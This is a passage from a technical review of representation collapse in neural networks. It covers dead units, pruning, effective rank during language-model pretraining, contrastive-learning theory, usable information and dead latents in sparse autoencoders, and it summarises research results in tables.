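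If the data came from a single cluster, the same collapse would lose nothing. In the two-cluster case, an analyst who needed the cluster labels would lose them all, though the likelihood would be equally good either way. This is a problem for the surplus view, because a latent can be unnecessary for fitting the data and still be what the analyst needs.

Wang and colleagues propose a one-to-one decoder as a remedy, so that different codes always produce different output distributions. The exact posterior of such a model cannot collapse, but an approximate posterior still can if the family of distributions used to approximate it is too restrictive.

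### Pruning by letting units die

Engineers often prune a trained network, which means deleting parts of it to save memory and computation. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) treats dead units as candidates for pruning. On the damage view, a dead unit is trapped. This is useful for pruning, because a unit that will not become active again is safe to delete.

Ordinary training noise pushes units into this state. Gradient descent estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so a live unit's weights shift slightly at random at each step. If a shift takes the unit's weighted sum below zero on every input, its gradient becomes zero and its weights stop moving. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested this explanation on small networks trained with 10,000 images of digits. Updating the weights with only the noise from the gradients produced about as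 many dead units as normal training did. Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of dead units, produced far fewer.

The Demon Pruning method deliberately makes units die. Many networks normalise each unit's weighted sum and then multiply it by a learned scale. Demon Pruning adds a penalty that shrinks these scales, which brings the scaled sums close to zero, where a small change can silence the unit. It also adds a little random noise to the weights of live units only. The penalty grows early in training and later fades so that the remaining units can recover. Every 1,000 steps, the method deletes the units that have died, so the rest of training runs on a smaller network.

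Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet with the Adam optimiser:

| | Full network | About 80% of weights removed | About 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units removed | none | 61.8% | 74.1% |
| Test accuracy | 74.98% | 71.52% | 66.34% |
| Training time | 1 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Computation per prediction | 1 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The best competing methods that also remove whole units reached 68.67% and 64.20% at similar sizes. Demon Pruning's advantage was less consistent when training used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, another common optimiser. It matched its competitors on one smaller network and did worse on another at high levels of pruning.

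These figures combine the effects of deleting dead units and killing live ones. Deleting dead units seems to have almost no effect on accuracy. In a smaller network trained with Adam, accuracy was nearly the same whether they were deleted during training or left in place, so few of them would have become useful again. Killing live units lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in the first pruned network and 8.6 in the second. ResNet-50 evidently had a great deal of spare capacity for this task, but not enough to lose three fifths of its units without losing accuracy.

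A defender of the damage view could point out that none of these networks had to learn a second task. The check for dead units is also fairly coarse. On ImageNet it uses 2,048 training images, so a unit as rarely active as network B's hazard marker would usually be mistaken for dead. A later section covers what pruned networks forget.

### Language models that improve as their rank falls

If lost capacity is usually surplus, a network should be able to improve while its effective rank falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) observed this in two families of open language models, OLMo and Pythia, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They took saved copies of the models from many points in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For each copy, they collected the last layer's representations of the final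 token in thousands of text passages and computed the effective rank of these representations. They also measured how steeply the eigenvalues decline from largest to smallest.

The prediction loss fell steadily throughout, but the effective rank went down, up and down again. Li and colleagues divide pretraining into three phases:

- In the warmup phase, while the learning rate is still increasing, the representations rapidly collapse onto a few dominant directions. The text that the model produces is repetitive and has little to do with the prompt.
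- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the representations spread over many more directions, and the effective rank grows two- to threefold.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates along the leading directions again and shrinks along the others.

The same sequence appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in layers throughout the network, although the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

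Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of a lookup model to find out what the models learned in each phase. The lookup model finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the training text and predicts whatever followed it there. On questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, these runs were four tokens or shorter 72% of the time. The models' agreement with the lookup model rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during the compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

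Across the saved copies of each model, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. Garrido and colleagues found the reverse in image networks, where accuracy generally rose with rank. However, they compared separate training runs, whereas Li and colleagues followed single runs over time. Accuracy keeps improving late in training, so anything that declines then will correlate negatively with it. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

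They also built a small linear model that goes through the same phases, which may explain why compression need not mean loss. The model first separates the common classes and then spreads them out. Because it has fewer dimensions than classes, it then separates the rare classes mostly by reusing directions that are already strong, so its effective rank falls while it is learning about them. The compression disappeared when all the classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for all of them. It also disappeared under a squared-error loss, but with unequal classes that model learned only the most common ones. Real language models have unequal token frequencies and far fewer dimensions than tokens, though they are not linear.

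The stages that follow pretraining, together called post-training, moved the effective rank in opposite directions. Li and colleagues measured this in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters and three stages of post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and it raised the rank.
- Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and this raised the rank further.
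- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check and rewards correct ones. It lowered the rank.

Higher rank did not always come with better performance. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a smaller OLMo-2 model from different points in pretraining. Copies from later in pretraining had a higher rank and fitted new conversations from the fine-tuning dataset better, but their loss on conversations from another dataset levelled off or rose. These differences may be due to the later copies' extra pretraining rather than their higher rank.

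Lower rank also had a drawback. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. But with 256 attempts, the model from before this stage solved more problems. Allowing 256 attempts makes the test more sensitive to solutions that a model rarely finds. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to 23%. The reinforcement learning apparently made the model more reliable on solutions it already found fairly often, but less likely to find unusual ones.

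Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tested compression together with pruning. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on formal logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. After training, it had a lower effective rank than a model trained only on ordinary text, and a higher average accuracy on 17 simple language tasks (87.4% against 77.3%). Pruning also harmed it less. With about a third of its weights removed, it did as well as the unpruned comparison model. When 40% of the weights were removed from each model, its accuracy fell by 14.4% of its original value, while the comparison model's fell by 24.7%.

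One would expect this if the compact model had packed its knowledge more efficiently. But training on logic may help in ways unrelated to rank, and Cheng and colleagues completed only one full run per condition. They also kept only tasks on which some model with symbolic pretraining had reached 80% accuracy, which may favour such models.

A fall in rank can also be harmless for one kind of input and harmful for another. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) retrained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast numerical series such as measurements over time. Its average effective rank on such series fell from about 50 to 27 as its forecasts improved. On ordinary text, the rank fell from about 165 to 25, and the model became much worse at predicting words. Testing only the forecasts would have suggested that the lost directions were not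 needed.

### Removing the strongest directions

A natural reading of the compression phase is that the model's knowledge stays in a few high-variance directions while the rest shrink. Li and colleagues also tested this idea by removing the ten directions with the largest variance from the representations of several models and measuring SciQ accuracy again. They then ran the test keeping only those ten directions, and repeated both tests with the top 50.

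| SciQ accuracy | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |

OLMo-2-7B lost almost no accuracy on SciQ without its ten strongest directions, which dominate the effective rank. With only those ten, it did worse than guessing, which would give about 0.25 because each question has four possible answers. The directions with less variance therefore held nearly everything the model needed for this test.

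The result shows that variance does not measure how useful a direction is in these models, but not that every weak direction matters. Li and colleagues removed either directions from the top of the spectrum or everything below the top 10 or 50. They did not report removing only the very weakest directions, many of which could still carry nothing useful.

The threshold is a good explanation of why latents collapse in variational autoencoders, but it does not justify ignoring low-variance directions elsewhere. The linear variational autoencoder loses its low-variance directions, probably because the noise in its code makes a weak signal hard to pass on. An ordinary language model adds no such noise to its representations, so a later layer can amplify a faint direction with large weights.

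### What average scores can miss

If lost capacity is surplus, deleting the collapsed part of a network should leave its performance unchanged, and forcing the network to keep that part should bring no benefit. The prediction concerns networks that still perform well, and Burda and colleagues' deletion test confirms it very clearly for them. It need not cover the transformers that Hofmann and Mäder damaged, which could hardly predict text and had clearly lost capacity they needed.

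However, the test measured an average over ordinary images, and the other results use similar averages, such as accuracy on ImageNet or on general science questions. Suppose deleting a latent affects only one image in ten thousand. A change of 0.06 nats in the average could then mean a change of 600 nats on each affected image, about seven times the total score of a typical digit. The average could stay within Burda and colleagues' bound even if the model failed completely on those images. For network B in the chemical plant example, the affected inputs would be the reports describing the dangerous pair of chemicals.

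## The view that harm depends on what the representation is later asked

On a third view, the effect of losing a direction depends on what the representation is later used for. This differs from the damage view, which treats the loss as harmful in itself, and the surplus view, which treats it as beneficial. If a network stops encoding colour, its representation can still be used to sort shapes, but not to sort paint samples by colour. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022) developed this view mathematically for contrastive learning in *What Shapes the Loss Landscape of Self Supervised Learning?* and concluded that dimensional collapse is "neutral to learning on its own".

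### When a direction collapses

The model is again a single linear layer, z = Wx, with random noise in place of image alterations, but here every copy of an input is noisy. Ziyin and colleagues examine the loss where the weights are close to zero, because a direction collapses if its weights settle at zero. Rotating all the output vectors together does not change a contrastive loss, so its expansion around W = 0 has no first-order or third-order terms. For Gaussian data and noise, the leading terms are

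L = −Tr(W B Wᵀ) + Tr(W Σ Wᵀ W Σ Wᵀ)

Σ is the covariance of the noisy inputs, and B is a matrix that depends on which contrastive loss the network uses. If the data and the noise vary along the same perpendicular directions, each direction can be treated separately. For a direction with weight w, the loss is

L = −bw² + s²w⁴

where b is the eigenvalue of B and s is the variance of the noisy inputs. If b is positive, the loss is lowest at w² = b / 2s², and the direction survives. If b is zero or negative, the loss is lowest at w = 0, and the direction collapses. Ziyin and colleagues prove that every local minimum has the highest rank that B and the layer's width allow, so a better minimum would not bring back a direction with negative b.

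For InfoNCE, let a be the variance of the data along a direction and c the variance of the noise. Pulling two copies of the same input together adds cw² to the loss. Pushing different inputs apart subtracts (a + c)w², because they differ in both content and noise. The noise terms cancel, leaving b = a, so plain InfoNCE keeps every direction along which the data vary.

To cause collapse deliberately, Ziyin and colleagues multiply the pushing term by a factor β and call the result β-InfoNCE. By their rule, direction i collapses when

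(1 − β)cᵢ ≥ aᵢ

Expanding their loss directly gives βaᵢ on the right instead of aᵢ, which makes collapse somewhat easier. Both versions give the same answer in the following example.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the inputs vary along two directions, shape and colour. Shape has a data variance of 1 and no noise, while colour has a data variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 1. For shape, the left side of the rule is 0 and the right side is 1, so shape survives with w² = 0.5. For colour, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.2, so colour collapses. If β were 1, colour would survive with w² of about 0.07.

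If a later task depends only on shape, this collapse can help, because a classifier trained on a few examples can no longer mistake a chance pattern in colour for a real one. If the task depends only on colour, no classifier can do better than guessing, although the rank is 1 in both cases.

Ziyin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with inputs made of two numbers, one for content and one for style, and a target proportional to the content. They trained the representation with β at 0.5 and then fitted a linear regression to it. When the noise affected both numbers equally, the regression's error rose as directions collapsed. When the noise affected only style, the error fell once style collapsed. If the target had depended on style instead, the error would have risen. The experiment confirms the logic of the view, but the researchers knew the later task and could choose the noise to suit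 it.

They also trained two deep image networks with SimCLR and plotted the loss as they rescaled the last layer's weights. Stronger alterations changed the loss surface around zero in the way the linear model predicts. This suggests that the mechanism is not limited to linear networks, but the experiment did not measure performance on later tasks.

### The dispute over the cause

In the earlier example of Jing and colleagues' theory, a direction with a data variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1.5 collapsed. In Ziyin and colleagues' model, the same direction has b = 1 and settles at w² = 1 / (2 × 2.5²) = 0.08, small but not zero. In their simulations, too, stronger noise shrank the weights without eliminating any direction, so they conclude that competition between data and noise cannot cause collapse by itself.

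Two differences between the models may explain the disagreement. Jing and colleagues added noise only to the second copy of each input, so pushing different inputs apart did not cancel the noise. They also derived exponential decay by assuming that the matrix X stays fixed, although X changes as the weights shrink.

Real contrastive networks do lose directions, and this has several other possible causes. In Ziyin and colleagues' analysis, SimCLR's version of the loss gives b = a − c/N, where N is the number of training inputs, so this effect is tiny on large datasets. Weight decay lowers b by a constant. Scaling all outputs to the same length can also cause collapse if the noise along a direction is strong enough. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) attributes collapse to large learning rates, which make the pushing force overshoot. In a simulation with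 50 points in 50 dimensions, a learning rate of 1 left all the points on one line.

Starting weights also affect whether representations collapse. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, found that unsupervised contrastive training did not cause collapse from a suitable starting point. It did from random starting weights, unless they limited the length of the output vectors and chose comparison inputs that were hard to tell apart. Limiting the length helped prevent collapse in their experiments, but a similar constraint can cause it in Ziyin and colleagues' linear model, so the cause remains unsettled. The third view does not depend on the cause, because losing the information a direction encoded matters in the same way however it was lost.

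### Rare features in contrastive training

Rare features add little variance, so they are at a disadvantage if data variance determines which directions survive. Ziyin and colleagues argue that whether it does depends on the loss. They compared SimCLR with the spectral contrastive loss, which penalises the squared similarity of different inputs, and predicted that under the spectral loss the alterations made to the inputs, rather than the data, would determine which directions survive.

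They trained small image networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with uneven class sizes. In the most uneven version, four classes had between 4,788 and 5,000 images each, three had between 74 and 212, and three had none. The spectral loss was more robust to the imbalance than SimCLR, especially without a projector. Because of the three missing classes, this test measures how well a network handles both rare and new classes.

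The explanation is less well supported than the result. In the linear model, two copies of an input share their content but have independent noise, so the average product of their outputs depends on the covariance of the data, not of the noise. By that calculation, the spectral loss also favours directions with high data variance. A theorem about the same loss, described below, supports this conclusion.

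*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account for a simplified transformer with one attention head. In this model, how strongly a unit learns a feature is proportional to the feature's frequency, so a feature a hundredth as common as the most common one ends up roughly a hundredth as strong. Imbalance also leaves fewer units that respond to a single feature and more that respond to a mixture.

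Their remedy is a form of temporary pruning. At each training step, it switches off the units with the smallest weights while the network computes its outputs, then updates all the weights. These units tend to encode rare features, so switching them off raises the loss on inputs that contain those features, and training then strengthens the features. In theory, this can make rare features about as strong as common ones. Because the units with the smallest weights tend to encode rare features, ordinary pruning by weight size could delete those features first.

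### Collapse that helps

Ziyin and colleagues cite *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that collapse can improve a network. Cosentino and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with small, moderate and large alterations to the images. The small alterations kept at least 90% of each image's area and barely changed its colours, while the large ones kept as little as 8% and changed the colours strongly. Larger alterations lowered the rank of the projector's weights and raised the accuracy of a classifier that used the encoder's output.

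They explain this with an upper bound on the loss that has two parts, one for matching altered copies of the same image and one for separating different images. The matching part is lowest when the projector deletes every direction along which the alterations move an image. More varied alterations span more directions, so the projector deletes more. With small alterations, the separating part dominates and pushes each image away from its nearest neighbour, even if both show the same kind of object.

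However, only the projector collapsed. The encoder's output kept a rank of about 512, the maximum, in all three settings. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from strong alterations while its projector collapses, but not that the representation people use benefits from losing directions. Cosentino and colleagues also point to earlier findings that projectors discard colour, rotation and shape while encoders retain them. The same collapse would be harmful if someone used the projector's output for a task about colour.

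### Merged subclasses and suppressed features

Collapse can also affect the representation that people use. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied two ways this happens. One occurs in supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of all inputs with the same label. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", nothing in the objective rewards a network for separating fluffy dogs from other dogs, so their representations may merge.

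Xue and colleagues prove that this merging is not inevitable in a linear model, because some solutions with the lowest possible loss still separate the subclasses almost perfectly on new data. But the solution with the smallest weights gives the subclass feature no weight. They suspect, but have not proved, that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions.

Xue and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this account in a deep network trained on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels. They used linear probes to test whether its representations could also separate the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, with some classes reaching about 80% before they declined. Accuracy on the broad labels did not drop, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the loss.

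The other failure, feature suppression, occurs without labels. If the output has too few dimensions for all the features, the smallest-weight solution keeps those with the most variance and drops the others, even if a later task needs them. Xue and colleagues tested this by adding a channel of random bits to CIFAR-10 images. The bits are unrelated to the picture but make images easy to tell apart. Widening the network raised accuracy on the ten classes from 34.4% to 76.7%. This benefit from extra dimensions is consistent with the damage view. But Xue and colleagues also prove that extra dimensions do not help when there are very many irrelevant features and the alterations preserve those features while disturbing the useful ones.

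Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses reduced both problems. Accuracy on the finer CIFAR-100 classes rose from 26.1% with the supervised loss alone to 41.4% with both losses. The unsupervised loss encourages the network to keep differences between examples that share a broad label.

### What the training task does not need

Information theory gives a general description of these failures. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applies it to two copies of an input, v₁ and v₂. A representation z of v₁ is sufficient if I(z; v₂) = I(v₁; v₂), so it keeps all the information v₁ contains about v₂. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation contains less information about v₁. Such a representation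 keeps all the information needed for the training task and no more.

For a later task T, they prove that

I(v₁; T) = I(z; T) + I(v₁; T | v₂)

when z is minimal and sufficient. The last term is the information about the task that v₁ contains and v₂ does not, and the representation loses all of it. Suppose each image has one of two equally likely shapes and, independently, one of two equally likely colours, and the alterations choose the colour anew for each copy. The two copies share only the shape. The minimal sufficient representation then contains one bit about shape and none about colour, so it loses nothing for a task about shape and the whole bit for a task about the first copy's colour.

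Wang, Guo and colleagues tested whether extra information would help. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, with and without an added term that rewards rebuilding the input from its representation, and fitted linear classifiers for several tasks:

| Later task | SimCLR | With rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes | 85.76% | 85.78% |
| Textures | 29.52% | 33.67% |
| Flowers | 42.81% | 54.16% |
| Traffic signs | 92.41% | 95.84% |

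The extra information made a large difference on flowers but none on the dataset used for training. Longer training also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 while lowering average accuracy on the other datasets. These results are good evidence for the third view, because the same representation was adequate for one task and deficient for another. But the effect may shrink with broader training data, since after training on ImageNet, the rebuilding term raised flower accuracy only from 93.52% to 94.53%.

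### Usable information

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In theory the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans from them.

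Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class of readers V, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction loss that any reader in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. For smaller classes, processing the input can raise it, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Researchers can estimate V-usable information by training two models, one with the input and one without, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains.

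Whether a loss matters can depend on the reader. Suppose a representation has three numbers. Two of them are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is their product. If the third number collapses, a small nonlinear network can still compute the product from the other two. A linear classifier that needs the product loses a full bit, because no weighted sum of the remaining numbers helps it predict better than chance.

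In fairness research, engineers train representations to hide attributes such as race or gender. Xu and colleagues found that, on three standard datasets, such representations hid the attribute well from the class of networks used in training, but other classes of networks extracted more of it. An auditor who concludes from one failed probe that a model has lost a concept could be wrong for the same reason.

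### A definition of harm

These ideas make it possible to define harm relative to a set of questions Q, a class of readers V and a distribution of inputs D. For a question q with answer Y, compare the representation Z before and after the collapse, using inputs drawn from D:

loss(q) = I_V(Z before → Y) − I_V(Z after → Y)

The collapse is harmful if this loss is positive for at least one question in Q, and harmless otherwise. The loss can also be negative, because a collapse may make the remaining information easier for the readers to use. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) similarly defines sufficiency and minimality relative to a class of readers.

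In the chemical plant example, network A loses only a copy, so its loss is zero for every question, even for linear readers. Network B's loss depends heavily on D. If one report in ten thousand describes the hazard, losing a perfect marker removes about 0.0015 bits per report on average, which an evaluator could easily dismiss as rounding error. If the evaluator builds a test set in which half the reports describe the hazard, the same collapse loses one bit per report.

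*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version of usable information for single inputs. It compares the probability that a model gives the correct answer with and without the input, and it is negative when the model does better without the input. On a hazardous report, a perfect marker raises this probability from 0.0001 to 1, a gain of 13.3 bits.

The definition covers only what readers can extract from a fixed representation. It leaves out the possibility that a network with duplicated or dead units is also less able to learn something new. One could count the network after further training as another reader, but the result would then depend on the length and method of that training.

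### Questions that nobody has listed

The main weakness of the third view is that nobody can use it to judge whether a collapse is harmful without first specifying Q. If Q contains only the training task, almost every collapse in a network that still performs well is harmless. If Q contains every possible question, any collapse that gives two previously distinguishable inputs the same representation is harmful, because nobody can tell them apart any more. The view is correct in both cases, but it is useful only to someone whose list of questions falls between these extremes.

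Trying to keep everything can also hurt performance. When Wang, Guo and colleagues increased the weight of their rebuilding term, accuracy on later tasks first rose and then fell, probably because the representation began to include noise. The damage view is still a reasonable default for people who cannot list the later tasks in advance. Manna and colleagues argue that using more of the available space improves later performance, but the extra directions may not be the ones those tasks need.

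Auditors are in an especially difficult position because they may be looking for a behaviour that nobody has described. They can narrow the problem by considering what the model's later layers, which also read its representations, can use. If a hidden phrase changes the model's output, the full set of activations at every layer between the input and the output must differ between texts with and without the phrase, so collapse cannot have erased the difference completely. But an auditor can see that difference only if the test inputs include the phrase. An auditor who does not know the phrase therefore lacks the right D as well as the right Q, and a more powerful class of readers cannot make up for the phrase's absence from the inputs.

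## Whether dead-unit counts and ranks show how much was lost

The damage view predicts that among similar networks, those with more dead units or a lower rank perform worse. Both numbers are easy to compute, but how well they measure damage depends partly on why units die. If something unrelated to the task can silence most of a layer, a high count of dead units is weak evidence that the network has lost anything it needs.

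### Why units start out dead

The best explanation of dead units so far comes from work on sparse autoencoders, whose units are called latents. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained autoencoders with identical settings on the activations of many different models. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. On the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Because the settings were identical, the differences had to come from the activations.

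A latent multiplies the activation vector x by its weights w, and it outputs zero if the result is negative. At the start of training its constant term is zero. If μ is the average activation, the latent's input splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Only the second part varies between inputs. Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant −10 from it, which the varying part is too small to offset, so the latent is dead before training begins. A latent with a weight of +0.01 gets a constant +10 and is active for every input.

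The offset γ measures how strongly the constant part dominates. It is the length of μ divided by the spread of the activations, which is the square root of their total variance. If the weights form a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, the constant part differs from latent to latent with a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√d. For any one latent, the varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, where ‖σ‖ is the spread. Among N inputs, the largest value of the varying part is about C standard deviations above zero, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. A latent is dead if its constant part is so negative that even this largest value can't lift it above zero. The probability of that is

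P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With an offset of 1, this is Φ(−4.26), or about one latent in 100,000. With an offset of 5 it is 20%, and with an offset of 15 it is Φ(−0.284), or 39%. It can never exceed 50%, because about half of all random weight vectors point towards the average activation and the other half point away from it.

By symmetry, an offset of 15 leaves another 39% of latents on for every input. Only 22% switch on and off as the input changes. A count of dead units misses the latents that are always on, although the same offset produces them.

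Many sparse autoencoders add a competition that can silence further latents. For each input, only the k latents with the largest values keep them, and the rest are set to zero. When the offset is large, the latents with the largest constant parts win on nearly every input, so a latent can have a positive input and still never produce an output. With n latents in total, the share of dead latents becomes approximately

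P(dead) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

If 64 of 8,192 latents can win, t is 2.42, and an offset of 15 leaves 98% of latents dead. As the offset grows, the dead share approaches 99.2%, where the same 64 latents win every time. The approximation is close for offsets above about 3.

Simon and colleagues compared the offset with the share of dead latents before training in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents with permanently negative inputs and 0.89 for latents that lost the competition, which is very good for a quantity that can be computed before training and has no fitted parameters. Some layers had fewer dead latents than the formula predicts because their activations included more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. A single extreme input can switch on a latent that would otherwise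 look dead.

### Slow recovery and a simple remedy

Training can revive both kinds of dead latent, but at very different speeds. In experiments on artificial data with an offset of 20, latents that had only lost the competition revived within about 200,000 steps, as the winning latents shrank. Latents with permanently negative inputs revived only as the autoencoder's bias, a learned vector that it subtracts from every activation, moved towards μ. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents never recovered.

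The bias moves slowly when the offset is large. At offsets of 5 or less, it covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. After two million steps, it had covered about 90% at an offset of 20, but only 50% to 70% at offsets of 30 or more, where 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead. This is partly because live latents learn to reproduce the average activation before the bias does, which reduces the reconstruction error that drives the bias.

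The remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the activations, which has the same effect as subtracting the average from every input. This cut the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to almost zero in ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3.

It also made the autoencoders more useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 known biological concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins, and counted how many of them at least one latent detected accurately in a middle layer of ESM3:

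| Latents in the autoencoder | Concepts found without subtraction | Concepts found with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest autoencoder with subtraction found more concepts than the largest one without it. Preventing the deaths therefore improved the result, as the damage view predicted. But having more live latents did not always help. A different treatment, which normalises each activation vector separately, reduced the share of dead latents in the ESM3 autoencoder from about 75% to about 20% by the end of training, yet the autoencoder found fewer concepts than with no treatment. ESM3 itself did not change, so none of these counts measured a loss in the model.

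Subtracting the average failed in Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 73% of latents were still dead before training and about 58% after it. Four of the 4,096 principal directions in Evo1's activations contain 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four can outcompete the rest and activate. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction left no dead latents. A layer can therefore have many dead latents because its average is far from zero or because its variance is concentrated in a few directions, and the count doesn't distinguish these causes.

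### Expert play with a handful of live units

In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) applied the same idea to agents that learn Atari games by trial and error. The first three layers of each agent's network kept their random starting weights, and only the later layers learned. The first layer that learned had 64 ReLU units, each with 3,136 inputs.

Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the screens have a large offset. A random encoder passes roughly the same offset to the next layer. The median offset of the encoders' outputs on Pong was 27.5, compared with 0.9 for the GPT-2 activations that Norton also tested. For an offset of 27.5, Simon and colleagues' formula gives about 44% dead units before training.

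Many more units than that were dead by the end of training. In an earlier study, Norton trained five Pong agents of this kind, and they finished with between 3 and 8 live units out of 64. Some units probably died during training, but Norton could not determine how many. In sparse autoencoders with artificially enlarged offsets and a high learning rate, most of the units that ended up dead had started alive, and most of those died within the first 50 steps. Norton suggests that units with many inputs are especially vulnerable, because small changes to thousands of weights can add up to a large change in a unit's weighted input.

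The five agents had few live units but still reached expert play. Their final scores were between +16 and +20 in a game where the best possible score is +21, and one agent scored +18.8 with three live units. However, they learned slowly, taking at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent whose encoder was trained.

Norton then subtracted the average screen from every screen, which reduced the offset without changing the game or the encoder. Between 59 and 63 units stayed alive, up from between 3 and 6. All agents with frozen encoders now reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained encoders on unaltered screens. Without the subtraction, none had reached that score within 50 million steps. The subtraction also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the extra live units may not fully explain the improvement.

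In Breakout, the same treatment left more units alive but did not clearly improve the average score. Norton also increased the number of live units by dividing the first trained layer's learning rate by 49. Between 36 and 46 units then survived, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, and the agents scored lower. A smaller learning rate can slow learning by itself, so this result does not cleanly test whether live units help, but it does show that an agent can have more live units and still perform worse.

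Norton first concluded that the number of live units measures a game's complexity, but withdrew that conclusion because the same game with the same encoders could leave either 3 or 63 units alive. The new evidence comes from small networks and three games, mostly with one run per setting. In three experiments, a check that the units counted as alive were the ones the agents used failed, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

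### Dead units and the ability to keep learning

Researchers who study loss of plasticity worry about slow learning, and since Sokar and colleagues' work many have treated dormant units as one of its causes. If they are right, the share of dead units should at least roughly indicate how much plasticity a network has lost.

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, trained small image networks on sequences of 500 tasks. In Continual ImageNet, each task is to tell two kinds of object apart. In Permuted MNIST, each task is to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels have been shuffled in a new way. To measure plasticity, they compared each network's accuracy while learning a late task with that of a new network trained on the same task in the same way. Some networks had a cap on the size of each unit's weights:

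| Tasks and training | Dead units in one hidden layer | Accuracy compared with a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Continual ImageNet, learning rate 0.001 | 90.0% | 28.2 points lower |
| Continual ImageNet, learning rate 0.001, capped weights | 71.3% | 6.8 points lower |
| Continual ImageNet, learning rate 0.0001 | 48.6% | 4.1 points higher |
| Permuted MNIST, learning rate 0.001, capped weights | 91.3% | 3.4 points higher |

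The three Continual ImageNet networks are in the order the damage view predicts, but one of them lost no plasticity even though almost half of its last hidden layer was dead. The Permuted MNIST network had a larger share of dead units, in its first hidden layer, than any of the three, yet it learned new tasks better than a new network did. Severe loss of plasticity and no loss are therefore both possible when 90% of a layer's units are dead.

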